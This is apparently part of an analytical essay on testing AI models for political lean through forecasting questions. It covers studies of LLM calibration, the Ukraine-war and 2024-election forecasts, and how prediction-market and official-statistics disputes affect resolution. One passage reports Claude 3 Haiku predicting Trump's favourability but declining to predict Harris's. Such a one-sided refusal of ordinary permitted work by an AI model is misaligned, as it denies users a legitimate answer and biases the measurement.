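Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. The questions resolved in October and November 2025. Nel concluded that every model was overconfident and that only Claude Opus 4.5 did better than always stating the base rate.

The results for the other four models are doubtful because of how Nel asked for probabilities. The prompt asked for "yes" or "no", followed by the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". A model that gives an event a 10% chance should write "no" and "10". If it instead wrote "no" and "90", meaning it was 90% sure of its "no", the scoring would treat this as a 90% forecast that the event would happen.

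Nel's own tables suggest that this happened often:

| Model | "Yes" answers | Probabilities of "yes" above 50% | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 123 | 0.120 | 0.227 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 257 | 0.284 | 0.339 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72 | 180 | 0.297 | 0.346 |
| Kimi-K2 | 81 | 222 | 0.298 | 0.347 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 299 | 0.395 | 0.433 |

GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 of the 300 questions, yet gave "yes" a probability above 50% on all but one. It probably misread the instruction and reported its confidence in its own answer instead of the probability of "yes". Nel attributes the model's poor calibration to extended reasoning, but a misread instruction is a simpler explanation. Claude is the only model whose number of "yes" answers roughly matches the number of questions on which it gave "yes" a probability above 50%.

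Claude's results still show some overconfidence. Claude gave 36 events a probability below 10%, averaging 5%, and seven of them happened, when about two should have. Of the 20 events it rated above 90%, only 14 happened. The same reporting mistake could account for some of those six misses, but it would not explain the unlikely events that happened.

Nel's sample included 55 questions on politics, but the results by subject leave them out. Those results do include 24 questions about elections, on which Claude's Brier score was 0.172. Nel counts elections among Claude's better subjects. However, only five of the 24 questions resolved "yes", and someone who answered 21% every time would have scored 0.165, which is slightly better. All five models have newer versions now.

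*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four older models on 150 questions from the first half of 2025, including 25 on politics and 25 on geopolitics. Each question was run with and without up to ten news excerpts. The excerpts improved GPT-5's Brier score on politics from 0.21 to 0.18 but worsened Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 0.22 to 0.26. With only 25 questions, differences this small could easily be chance. The prompt may also have caused the same confusion as Nel's, since GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of the geopolitics questions without news but had a Brier score of 0.40.

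In one of their examples, a model without news was asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. It predicted that they would not, citing precedent and the difficulty of changing policy. When given headlines from late April and May suggesting that such an increase was likely, it switched to yes. The tariffs did not exceed 150%. The error came from either the headlines or how much weight the model gave them, and scoring only the final forecast cannot show which.

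### How news about Ukraine changed forecasts

Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, tried to isolate the effect of sources by giving the same model different material about the same question. They used 111 Polymarket markets on the war in Ukraine from January 2025 to January 2026. Sixty-five were about territory, such as whether Russia would control a certain city by a certain date, and 46 were about diplomacy, including negotiations, sanctions and whether President Zelenskyy would wear a suit.

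The researchers chose about eight dates in the life of each market. On each date, four models forecast the market's price at several points over the following week, using only information available by that date. This produced about 93,000 forecasts. Three of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini, were supposed to have no knowledge of the outcomes. The fourth, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had training data from after the markets resolved, and the researchers included it as a comparison. Google and OpenAI have since released newer Gemini and GPT models.

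The material had five versions. The table compares each model's average error on territorial markets, a week ahead, with the error from simply repeating the current price. Negative numbers mean the model did better.

| Material | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market description and current price | −5.3% | +3.5% | +12.9% | −10.4% |
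| Description, price and price chart | −4.9% | +2.3% | +5.6% | −8.2% |
| Description, price and English news | −1.6% | +5.9% | +16.9% | −9.6% |
| All English material: chart, news, war map and traders' comments | +1.0% | +15.5% | +19.4% | −9.4% |
| All English material plus Ukrainian military sources | −1.8% | +12.3% | +15.5% | Not tested |

The English news consisted of 16,457 articles, mostly from Western media. The Ukrainian material included Telegram posts by soldiers, journalists and analysts, along with daily casualty reports from the Ukrainian General Staff. The researchers limited this material to Ukrainian perspectives to test the effect of adding those sources, not of balancing them.

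The three models that did not know the outcomes all made larger errors when given the full English material than when given only the description and price. The increases were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, news alone explained little of the increase, so most of it must have come from the map, the traders' comments or the combination.

The clearest result is that the forecasts of Russian capture were above the market's actual price a week later. The next table shows by how much, and how the extra material changed the forecasts.

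| Model | Excess with description and price only | Change from all English material | Change from adding Ukrainian sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.8 points | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.0 points | +2.4 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | +3.2 points | +1.4 | −0.3 |

The English material moved all three models' forecasts towards Russian capture. The changes for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini remained significant after correction, but Flash's did not. Each change is the difference between two forecasts of the same price, so neither the outcome nor the market's accuracy affects it. The two significant changes are strong evidence that this collection of material raised those models' forecasts. The Ukrainian sources had a much smaller effect in the opposite direction.

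It is harder to establish whether the English material made the forecasts less accurate. Khandoga and colleagues use two easily confused standards of comparison.

Only three of the 65 territorial markets resolved "yes", under rules that relied on front-line reports and maps. Polymarket's prices overstated the chance of capture by an average of 3.5 percentage points. This estimate depends heavily on a few events, because two more captures would have raised the share of "yes" outcomes by about three points and removed most of the gap.

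Because there were so few captures, the researchers judged the models by the market's later price instead. The figures in the last table are therefore differences from a price that was probably too high.

The English material raised the models' average excess over the market price from 2.0 to 3.4 points. The researchers describe this as nearly matching the market's own excess of 3.5 points, but that figure is measured from the outcomes. The two errors therefore add together, and if both estimates are right, the models overstated the chance of capture by up to about seven points.

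The same problem affects the study's most striking figure. When the English material moved a forecast towards capture, the shift was wrong 64% to 72% of the time, depending on the model. The study judged this by the later market price, not by whether Russia took the city. Khandoga and colleagues compared these rates with the 50% they would expect from chance.

But 50% is probably the wrong benchmark. If a market starts at 20% and drifts down to zero as the deadline approaches without a capture, its price falls in most weeks, so even an upward push chosen by coin flip would usually be wrong. Since 62 of the 65 markets ended at "no", many prices must have followed a path like this. Falling prices could also explain part of the models' 2.0-point excess before they received any news, since simply repeating each day's price would also have produced forecasts that were too high a week later.

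The p-value for these pushes, below one in a million, is also too small. An error rate of 64% in 65 independent markets would give a p-value of about 0.03. The researchers must have counted repeated forecasts on the same market as separate evidence, although they treat the market as the independent unit elsewhere.

The paper concludes that the news text caused the errors, rather than the models' ignorance of the outcomes. Its evidence is Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose training data covered the outcomes. The upward shifts in that model's forecasts were still wrong 72% of the time, about as often as those of the other models. But falling market prices would also produce similar error rates in all four models, so this comparison cannot show whether the text or the falling prices caused the errors. A better test would use markets in which Russian captures were about as common as failures, or would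 compare the English news with irrelevant text that raised forecasts equally often.

The 46 diplomatic markets served as a control. The English material did not harm the models' forecasts on these markets, and it slightly improved Flash's. If long prompts simply confused the models, these forecasts should have become worse too. The Ukrainian military sources, which contained little about negotiations, increased the errors of both Gemini 2.5 models by about 6%. This is good evidence that the material's content mattered as well as its length. It does not address the problem of falling prices, which depends on how often each kind of market resolved "yes".

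Khandoga and colleagues also examined 444 of the models' written explanations. The explanations included "if Russia succeeds" 60 times and never "if Ukraine succeeds". They described Russia as advancing into territory 77 times and never described Ukraine that way. The researchers interpret this as framing that favours the attacker. But Russia was the side attacking most of these cities, and many of the questions were about whether it would succeed, so even perfectly accurate explanations would mention Russian advances more often.

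Khandoga and colleagues conclude that the distortion comes mainly from the sources, not the models. Their figures support this only for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because most of the excess in the other two models was present before they read any news. The effect of the same text also varied widely between models. The English material moved Gemini 2.5 Pro about five times as far as Flash, although the researchers say the two share training data.

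None of these figures measures left–right lean. The researchers did not ask how expectations about Russian advances differ between the left and the right, so an error towards predicting Russian capture does not clearly indicate a lean either way. The average error in one direction also accounted for only 2% to 9% of the models' mean squared error.

### Predicting the 2024 US election

Two earlier studies come closer to measuring partisan lean, because they concern the Democratic and Republican candidates for president.

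*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) uses answers that models gave almost daily during the 2024 campaign. The prompt asked them to predict what percentage of voters in the exit polls would view Kamala Harris or Donald Trump favourably. Some of the models could search the web. The models tested, which include GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are all old now.

All nine model configurations that gave usable answers about Harris overstated her popularity. The median prediction was about 60%, 10 to 15 percentage points above the average of five opinion polls. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o predicted well over 80%. Web access did not consistently help.

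The results for Trump depended on the poll. The models' predictions were typically five to eight points below the Gallup and Quinnipiac results, but above those of the other three polls. They were 10 to 15 points above the result of one poll, by ABC News and Ipsos. The median model overstated Harris's popularity by about as much, so part of the error may be a tendency to predict that candidates are popular. Either a partisan lean or Harris's shorter time as a candidate would explain the larger errors about her. The models' training text contained years of polling about Trump as a presidential candidate and little or none about Harris as one.

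Parikh and colleagues say the overall pattern resembles a left-leaning error, but warn against treating it as the models' own ideology. A model may have learned from text in which Harris's supporters were overrepresented. The comparison is also imperfect because the researchers asked for predictions of the November exit polls but compared them with polls from July to October, three of which covered all adults, not just voters. That mismatch is unlikely to explain an error of 30 points, but it could matter for errors of five.

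Some models refused to answer, and they did not always treat both sides equally. Claude 3 Haiku predicted Trump's ratings but declined to predict Harris's. A test of political lean that leaves out refusals could therefore be misleading, especially if a model refuses more often when the honest answer would be unwelcome to one side.

Bradshaw, Miller and Warnick (2024), in *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I*, published a forecast the day before the US presidential election. They asked a model what percentage of the vote each candidate would win in each state. They used the probability the model assigned to every whole number from 0 to 100, rather than a single answer. From these probabilities they calculated each candidate's chance of winning each state, and then the result of the electoral college.

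The forecast gave Harris a 95% chance of victory and had her winning by 303 electoral votes to 235, but Trump won. The model tended to favour Democrats in swing states but not in safe states. It also favoured Democrats over Republicans in most of the hypothetical contests the researchers tried.

The 95% was too confident partly because Bradshaw and colleagues multiplied the states' probabilities as if each state voted independently. But a candidate who does unexpectedly well in Pennsylvania is likely to do well in Michigan too. Suppose a candidate has a 60% chance in each of seven swing states and needs four of them. The chance of winning at least four is 71% if the states are independent, but only 60% if they all move together.

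For the same reason, the results in the 50 states and the District of Columbia are closer to one test of the model's political lean than to 51 separate tests. An unbiased forecaster could also have expected Harris to win. The imaginary contests have no outcomes, so the model's predictions about them can't be checked.

The two studies show that some models' errors about one election favoured the Democratic candidate, and that letting a model search the web was not enough to correct such errors. Neither study shows how today's models forecast.

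### The missing test of political lean

No published study seems to have taken a large set of resolved political questions, recorded which side each outcome would favour, and calculated a model's lean. The studies of accuracy did not record which side outcomes would favour, and those that examined political direction covered one war and one election.

Resolved questions are plentiful, but someone would still have to label the political direction of each one. Li and colleagues drew their sample from more than 600,000 Polymarket markets. Nel has published 1,531 Kalshi questions, although the 300 in the test included only 79 on politics and elections, enough to detect a lean of about 0.15.

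Timing is a harder constraint. A convincing test needs questions that resolved under presidents of both parties, but for a model whose training data run into 2025 or later, every US question that resolved after its training cutoff did so during Donald Trump's second presidency. US questions alone can't meet that need before 2029 unless a Democrat takes office sooner. Questions from countries with different governments could provide a comparison earlier, but the tester would have to decide separately what counts as left and right in each country.

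## Who decides what happened

A lean is the average gap between forecasts and outcomes, so a mistake in recording the outcomes distorts it just as much as a mistake in the forecasts. The argument that this record needs no arbiter has three premises:

1. The model commits to a probability before anyone knows the outcome.
2. A rule written in advance fixes what will count as the outcome.
3. All sides accept the verdict that the rule produces.

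If all three hold, the score rests on nobody's opinion of the disputed fact.

In a live test, the tester stores the model's forecast, such as "70%", with its date. The developer then cannot claim that the forecast meant something else, as Tetlock's experts could with theirs. It is harder to set a rule for deciding what happened and to get people to accept it.

### Rules that leave room for judgement

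In May 2025 Polymarket opened a market on whether President Zelenskyy of Ukraine would wear a suit before July. In late June he went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. The BBC and Reuters called the outfit a suit, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket caught in crossfire over Zelenskyy suit bet*. Some traders replied that a suit needs matching pieces or a tie.

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes UMA, the system Polymarket uses to settle disputes over what happened. Anyone may propose an answer by depositing money as a bond, and the answer stands if nobody challenges it within a set period. If the dispute continues, holders of UMA's digital token vote, and those who stake more tokens get more votes.

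The suit market went through three disputes, and more than 92% of the voting power opposed "yes" each time, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. The market resolved to "no" on July 8, after $242 million of trading. In May, the voters had also ruled that a similar outfit was not a suit. Traders seem to have noticed and were forecasting the voters' decision, since a "yes" share, which would have paid a dollar, never cost more than 20 cents in the final days. A model that expected a T-shirt would have scored much better than one that foresaw the exact outfit but called it a suit, as the BBC did.

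*Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports a Wall Street Journal analysis which found that some token holders who ruled on disputes had money at stake in the same markets. The ten largest accounts cast more than half of the votes in most disputed markets, according to The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket dispute over Strategy's May Bitcoin sale*. UMA's co-founder rejected claims that anyone had manipulated the suit vote. Even if he is right, the voters decided what "suit" meant when they could already see who would gain from each answer.

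Under another Polymarket rule, in 2024, the outcome depended on whether a "preponderance of evidence" suggested that Barron Trump had helped to create a digital coin called DJT. UMA's voters gave their verdict, and Polymarket then announced that they had got it wrong, according to The Block's *Polymarket contradicts UMA's resolution on Barron Trump's involvement with DJT token*. The rule set a standard of proof but named no source that could meet it, so the decision was left to an arbiter.

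Disputed markets are rare. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counts 2,358 of them, less than 1% of the markets settled through UMA. About a fifth of the 558 disputed events that Wen and colleagues collected were political. They also tested whether four AI models could predict from a market's rules whether its outcome would be disputed. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from conflicting reports and late confirmations, and that wording matters little. The models may have just been bad at spotting loose wording, but a tester should not assume that a rule that looks clear will prevent a dispute.

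### Figures that change or never appear

The tariff question avoids arguments over words by naming a number and the body that publishes it, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). But official numbers can change. The bureau first estimated that US employers added 29,000 jobs in September 2026 (Horsley, *The U.S. added only 29,000 jobs in September*, 2026). It later raised the estimate to 60,000, then cut it to 3,000 on December 4 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Payroll Data Put Combined September-October Gain at 147,000*, 2026). The answer to "Did employers add more than 50,000 jobs in September?" therefore changed from no to yes and back to no.

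The rule must specify which estimate counts. Using the first one settles the question soonest and prevents later revisions from reopening it, but first estimates can err in the same direction for months. The bureau, for example, lowered its earlier figures for May, June, July and August 2026. When early figures are too high under a Republican president, a test that relies on them counts too many of his supporters' predictions as correct, even if no one cheated.

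Sometimes the figure needed to resolve a question is never published. The US government shut down from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics could not collect October's prices. Accrue's *October Inflation* gives the rules for a market that was to resolve when the bureau released its October inflation report. The market had $282,000 in bets. The bureau never issued the report, and the rules include no substitute.

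The bureau still needed October values to calculate November's index. BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* explains that the bureau reused September's prices and, for rents, April's. Reusing April's rents meant that the index showed no rent increase for October. The bureau surveys each group of homes every six months, so the effect lasted until it returned to the same homes in April 2026. It acknowledges that reusing old prices can understate inflation when prices are rising. Measured underlying inflation fell to a four-year low in November, and Bloomberg Law's *'Swiss Cheese' CPI Report Raises Doubts About US Price Data* (2025) reported that economists agreed "something was off". Scored against this index, a model that had correctly forecast the true rise in prices would have seemed to lean towards the tariff's opponents.

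The bureau could have estimated the missing prices another way, but it did not, partly because it feared that people would see last-minute judgement as manipulation. It preferred a previously published method with a known flaw to a possibly better one chosen after the event. A tester who follows a resolution rule to the letter makes the same choice.

### A map with a false advance

Polymarket settles many bets on the war in Ukraine using the map published by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington. Struct's *Will Russia capture all of Myrnohrad by December 31* reproduces one set of rules. The answer was "yes" if ISW's map showed the whole town in red by the deadline, ignoring any sliver of grey along the border. If ISW's map became unavailable, the market could use the map of DeepState, a Ukrainian project, and then a consensus of credible reporting.

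Another market on the same town had a deadline of November 15, 2025. That night someone at ISW edited the map to show a Russian advance that no evidence supported. The market paid out, and the edit was gone by morning. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*, people had put $1.3 million into this market, and some stood to make profits of up to 33,000%. ISW (2025) called the edit "unauthorized and unapproved" and apologised to its readers.

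The market followed a rule that everyone could see beforehand, and the verdict was false. The rules for the December market exclude "temporary glitches or errors in the map", which would cover such a case. But then someone has to decide what counts as an error, which requires a view on who holds the town.

ISW had never agreed to act as referee, and it told reporters that it "strenuously objects" to the use of its maps for betting. Meduza's *Ukrainian war tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* (2025) reports a similar complaint from DeepState about a site that displayed its map for gamblers. An organization that does not want to be a referee has no reason to keep its output stable for the people who rely on it. However, ISW now marks its map as provisional while staff are editing it and as final when they finish, so a question can specify the final version.

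Honest mistakes are possible too. Khandoga and colleagues note that both maps are expert assessments, not direct observations. In late October 2025, ISW's map showed Russia in control of a railway in the city of Kupiansk, but DeepState's did not. Anyone who settles a question by one of these maps is relying on its analysts' judgment. An error also matters more when one answer is rare. Only three of the 65 territorial markets in Khandoga and colleagues' study resolved "yes", so one false capture would have made up a third of the captures.

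### When one side stops trusting the source

A correct figure is little use in a political test if half the audience rejects it. On August 1, 2025, President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, after a jobs report that he accused her, without evidence, of manipulating. The report showed 73,000 new jobs for July and cut the figures for May and June by 258,000, according to Newsday (2026). The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) points out that the commissioner plays no part in producing these estimates and sees them only shortly before their release.

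The bureau's figures still seem to be trustworthy. Mutikani (2026) reported a year later that there had been no evidence of manipulation, and that the bureau had since published job losses and a jump in inflation. The Senate had just confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an economist from within the agency, as the bureau's new head, after opposition from some Republicans blocked Trump's first choice, a conservative critic of the bureau. In December 2026 the bureau published a figure that officials trying to please the president would have been very unlikely to choose. Employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

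Concerns about the bureau remain. More than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026, and a shortage of money had forced it to collect fewer prices. The administration also plans to remove job protections from about 50,000 federal employees. Erica Groshen, who ran the bureau from 2013 to 2017, fears that statisticians will be among them.

Public trust has moved much more than the evidence has. AP-NORC (2026) asked Americans whether they had at least a moderate amount of trust in information from federal agencies:

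| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 26% | 49% |
| Democrats | 72% | 41% |

Marketplace's *How much Americans trust government data depends on politics* (2020) reports that almost half of Trump's supporters distrusted federal economic data before the 2016 election, and that who believed the figures had changed drastically by 2020, after he took office in 2017.

The partisan split may be narrower for statistics than for government information in general. In SSRS's *The public's views on the value of federal statistics*, 56% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats said they tended to trust federal statistics. People may doubt what a health agency tells them about vaccines and still accept a price index. But when YouGov asked a more pointed question, 20% of Democrats and only 3% of Republicans said none of the government's statistics were reliable.

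People who accept a source can therefore stop trusting it before the question resolves. If a tester had persuaded Democrats and Republicans in October 2024 to settle a question about 2026 by federal figures, the Democrats might have come to doubt those figures by the time the answer arrived. This risk is especially high for a question that stays open across a presidential election.

### Does naming the source change the question?

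The critic who raised the case of manipulated inflation figures with the contestant also argued more broadly that naming the government's figures in the rule changes the question from "Will inflation rise?" to "Will this administration say that inflation rose?" People who expect both higher prices and doctored statistics may then give forecasts that look less partisan than their beliefs about prices.

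The contestant replied that such questions are merely less politically charged, so a tester needs more of them. The contestant also said that tournament forecasters routinely adjust to the details of the resolution criteria, and that the two expectations are unlikely to cancel out exactly.

An example helps in judging between them. Suppose that neither forecaster below expects an official figure above 3% unless inflation really is above 3%.

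| | Democrat | Republican |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that inflation really exceeds 3% | 80% | 60% |
| Chance that the official figure would show this | 75% | 100% |
| Forecast for an official figure above 3% | 60% | 60% |

The two disagree by 20 points about prices but agree on the official figure. The contestant is right that such a question does not create a false lean, because it has no charge and so adds nothing to an estimate that weights questions by charge.

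Asking more questions about official inflation would not help, however, if suspicion of the bureau cancels the disagreement on every one of them. The test would also make a model that had absorbed both of the Democrat's beliefs look neutral, because the model would forecast 60% for official inflation. But if a shopper asked whether prices will rise by more than 3%, the model would say 80%. If the bureau is honest and the real chance is 60%, that answer is 20 points too high, and the test has missed the error.

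The contestant's second defence is that biases on different issues are correlated, so a tester can infer a bias about one subject from questions about others. That is sometimes true, but Kay and colleagues found a partisan gap in economists' growth forecasts and no comparable gap in their inflation forecasts.

The objection matters more when the forecaster has a stronger suspicion of manipulation. If the Democrat thought there was a 2% chance that officials would hide high inflation, the forecast for the official figure would be 78%, and 18 of the 20 points of disagreement would remain. There is no evidence so far that US inflation figures are manipulated, so a well-informed forecaster has little reason to separate the two questions today. The critic would be right about a country whose government is known to falsify its statistics.

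A tester can also measure the suspicion directly by asking the model to forecast both the official figure and a private firm's price index. Each index has its own quirks, but a high forecast for the private index and a low one for the official figure indic
ate distrust of the bureau's data.

### What wrong verdicts do to the scores

Random mistakes do little harm. Suppose that 5% of verdicts are wrong, whatever the true answer. An event with a 90% chance of happening will then go down in the record as a "yes" with probability

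0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86

The best report is therefore 86%. In general, if e is the error rate, the best report for an event with probability p is p + e(1 − 2p), which is always closer to 50% than p is. A forecaster who reports 90% instead worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.04², or 0.0016. Random mistakes also don't favour either side on average, provided that the events favouring each side are equally numerous and equally likely.

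Mistakes that favour one side are far more damaging. Suppose a model gives 60% to an event that favours the left, and the event happens. The question should contribute 0.60 − 1 = −0.40 to the model's lean. If the record wrongly has "no", it contributes +0.60 instead, a full point further left. Every wrong verdict in the right's favour has this effect, and every wrong verdict in the left's favour has the opposite one:

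Apparent lean = true lean + share of questions wrongly decided for the right − share wrongly decided for the left

If 5% of all questions are wrongly decided in favor of the political right, an unbiased model appears to lean left by 0.05. A test with 750 independent questions could detect a lean of that size, and 38 wrong verdicts would be enough to produce it. A larger test with the same error rate would make the false result look more certain.

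The same arithmetic is a reason to be cautious about AI resolvers. For example, the agents that Bosse and colleagues used were wrong on about 4% of questions. If a resolver shares the slant of the model under test, the resolver's mistakes will hide that slant. A model with a true slant of 0.05 to the left would look neutral if the resolver wrongly decided 5% of the questions for the left.

A wrong verdict doesn't affect comparisons between models on the same questions, because it shifts each model's measured lean equally. If a corrupt statistics office published false figures, every model could look biased, but the same model would still lean further left.

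### Why a procedure is easier to agree on than a verdict

It is easier for two sides to agree beforehand on which figure will settle a question than to agree on what happened once they know whom the answer helps. Supporters of a tariff, for example, can agree to use the consumer price index without conceding anything about tariffs. They may even think the index is slightly inaccurate, as long as they don't expect its errors to hurt their side.

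Agreeing in advance on how to resolve a question is attractive to people who disagree about the answer. Suppose an opponent of the tariff puts the chance of inflation above 3% at 70%, and a supporter puts it at 30%. The opponent expects a Brier score of 0.21 for her own forecast and 0.37 for his. He expects the reverse. Each expects to score better, so both have a reason to sign before the inflation figure is published. Afterward, whoever scored worse has a reason to object to the figure.

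People who sign can still reject the result. Responsible Statecraft quotes a saying among Polymarket gamblers: "If I win, skill. If I lose, rigged." But someone who accepted the index in January and rejects it in December has to explain what changed, and others can judge the explanation. Learning that a map was forged would justify the change, but disliking the number would not.

People who never agreed to how an outcome would be decided are harder to hold to the result. For example, a voter who reads that a model leans left did not choose the index and may not trust the people who did.

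The argument for doing without an arbiter is slightly overstated, because someone still has to report what happened, and the score depends on that report. But reporting an outcome can take less judgment than marking an answer. An economist who marks a model's answer on tariffs must decide whether tariffs raise prices, while a clerk who resolves the forecast only has to read a number from a table that both sides chose in advance. This advantage shrinks the more a question resembles "Did he wear a suit?", because resolving that kind of question also takes judgment.

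### Making verdicts harder to dispute

Opponents can write the criteria together. In what psychologists call adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and agree in advance which results would count for each side. For the tariff, one economist from each camp would agree on the index, the release that counts, the substitute if that release never appears, and the date after which revisions are ignored. They should then test their wording on past cases. Someone who tested the word "suit" on the outfit Zelenskyy wore in May would have found the problem before people bet on it.

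Several sources are safer than one, if the rule uses them properly. Polymarket's rules for Myrnohrad listed three, but the second would be used only if the first was unavailable, so a disagreement between maps could not affect the result. A rule that required two of three maps to agree would have been much harder for one person at ISW to defeat. If three sources each err 5% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time. Real sources are less independent. Mapmakers, for example, may study the same footage and make the same mistake.

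Some questions will need human judgement under any rule, and a panel with equal numbers from each party can provide it. Its members should decide only whether the criteria were met, and they should not see the models' forecasts or have a financial stake in the answer. Requiring a majority of each party's members prevents either party from outvoting the other. This panel would resemble the one Hall helped assemble for Forum AI, but it would decide narrower questions.

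AI models could do some of this work cheaply. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the best of five models with web access reached the same verdict as UMA in 232 of 259 disputes. UMA's voters may have been wrong, so this agreement does not show that the model was right. The researchers also relied on an instruction to keep the models from using pages published after the vote, so some models may have read the verdict.

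When a panel cannot agree, it can drop the question. This is harmless if the reason has nothing to do with the answer. For example, the shutdown would have prevented October's inflation report whether prices were rising or falling. But people mostly dispute results they dislike, and dropping those questions biases the scores.

Suppose a model gives each side an even chance on 100 questions, and each side's expectation comes true on 50, so the model has no lean. Republicans then dispute ten of the 50 results that went against them, Democrats dispute none, and the tester drops the ten. The Democrats' expectation came true on 40 (44%) of the remaining 90 questions, but the model had given it a 50% chance, so the model now appears to lean left by 0.056. A party could make any model appear biased against it by disputing the results that went against it.

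To prevent this, the tester should list the permitted grounds for exclusion in advance and let the blinded panel decide whether they apply. The tester should also calculate the lean twice more, once with every disputed question awarded to the left and once with every one awarded to the right. In the example, the results are zero and 0.10, so the disputes alone could account for the apparent lean. The gap between the two results equals the share of questions in dispute. At UMA's dispute rate, the gap would be less than 0.01. Political questions may attract more disputes than that, but even at 3% the gap would be smaller than the 0.05 lean the test is designed to detect.

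## Which disputed claims can be forecast, and who picks them

A tester has to turn a dispute into a question before writing rules for settling it. Some disputes barely change when rephrased this way, but others lose the point people were arguing about.

### Five kinds of claim about crime

"The murder rate will rise next year" is a claim about a future quantity, so it is already almost a forecasting question. The tester can name the FBI's annual figures as the source and set a threshold and a date, and the question will still cover nearly everything the two sides disagreed about.

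The claim "Crime rose while Biden was president" is about the past, so a model's training text already contains the figures and years of argument over whether to trust them. A tester could ask instead whether the FBI will raise its figures for those years by more than 2% before 2028. But people who distrust the figures may think that victims don't report crimes to the police. No revision would correct that, so a model could forecast the revision perfectly and still be wrong about whether crime rose.

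"Cutting police budgets raises crime" is a causal claim. A tester can ask whether crime will rise in a city that has just cut its police budget, but a rise wouldn't show that the cut caused it. The cause could also be a recession that forced the cut, or something unrelated.

Whether the United States has hundreds of mass shootings a year depends on the definition. Some researchers count every incident in which at least four people are shot, and others count only those in which at least four die, which gives a far smaller number. A forecasting question can specify either count and resolve cleanly. The forecast then tests what the model knows about that count, although the original dispute was about which incidents should be called mass shootings.

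"It is worse to jail an innocent person than to free a guilty one" is a value judgement. A tester could ask whether most Americans will agree with it in next year's polls, but the answer would only show how popular the view is. The critic who argued with the contest winner about manipulated inflation figures also pointed out that people can expect the same consequences from a policy and disagree about whether they are good. The winner accepted this, but replied that most arguments about inequality, for example, concern its effects on things like growth and crime, which a model can describe correctly or incorrectly. The critic doubted that testing claims about those effects would settle much, because someone who favours inequality for its own sake will look for new advantages after losing an argument about an old one. That is a fair prediction about people, but the factual claims can still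 be tested.

Of the five, causal claims matter most for a political test, because people usually support or oppose a policy based on what they think it will do.

### If the Democrats win

The obvious way to forecast an effect is to ask a conditional question, such as "If the Democrats win the 2026 midterm elections, will the US economy shrink in 2027?" Metaculus publishes such questions in pairs, one for if the condition is met and one for if it isn't. After the election, the tester discards the forecast whose condition didn't come true and later scores the other.

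Discarding forecasts whose conditions don't occur does not weaken the incentive to be honest, because it multiplies the expected Brier penalty of every possible report by the same number, the chance that the condition occurs. But it leaves many forecasts unscored. The Democrats won in November 2026, so nobody will score what a model predicted for a Republican victory. The loss is greatest for unlikely policies, since a hundred questions whose conditions each have a 10% chance will yield about ten scores.

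A bigger problem is that a correct answer may reveal nothing about cause and effect. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) points out that a weak economy could help the Democrats win in 2026 and then continue into 2027. In that case, the economy would do worse after Democratic victories even if the victories did no harm.

Suppose that, a year before the election, there is an even chance that the economy will be weak on election day. The Democrats win 80% of the time if it is weak and 40% of the time if it is strong. The economy then shrinks in 30% of cases after a weak start and in 5% after a strong one, whoever wins. Out of 1,000 such elections:

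| Economy on election day | Democrats win | Economy then shrinks | Republicans win | Economy then shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (500) | 400 | 120 | 100 | 30 |
| Strong (500) | 200 | 10 | 300 | 15 |
| Total | 600 | 130 (22%) | 400 | 45 (11%) |

The best forecasts of a recession are 22% if the Democrats win and 11% if the Republicans do. A model that gives these forecasts will earn the best expected score, but a reader could easily conclude that electing Democrats doubles the risk of a recession, when in this example the election result has no effect on that risk.

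FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, reports in *Introducing Decision Forecasts* that it asked Claude Opus 5 how likely it was that an event caused mainly by AI would do more than $1 billion of damage. The model's estimate was 62% if, before the end of 2026, the United States legislated a pause in training the most advanced AI systems, and 8% if it did not. The model's explanation was that Congress would pass a pause only after a shock, and that the shock, rather than the pause, would probably do the damage. The model also put the chance of a pause at only 1.5%, so nobody is likely to score the 62%.

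One remedy is to divide the question further. In the election example, a tester could ask for separate forecasts for a weak and a strong economy. The answers would be 30% for both parties in a weak economy and 5% for both in a strong one, so the false effect would disappear. Alexander suggests doing this with many variables at once. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations, which would exhaust a human forecaster but take an AI system little effort. He knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but no studies of how well it works.

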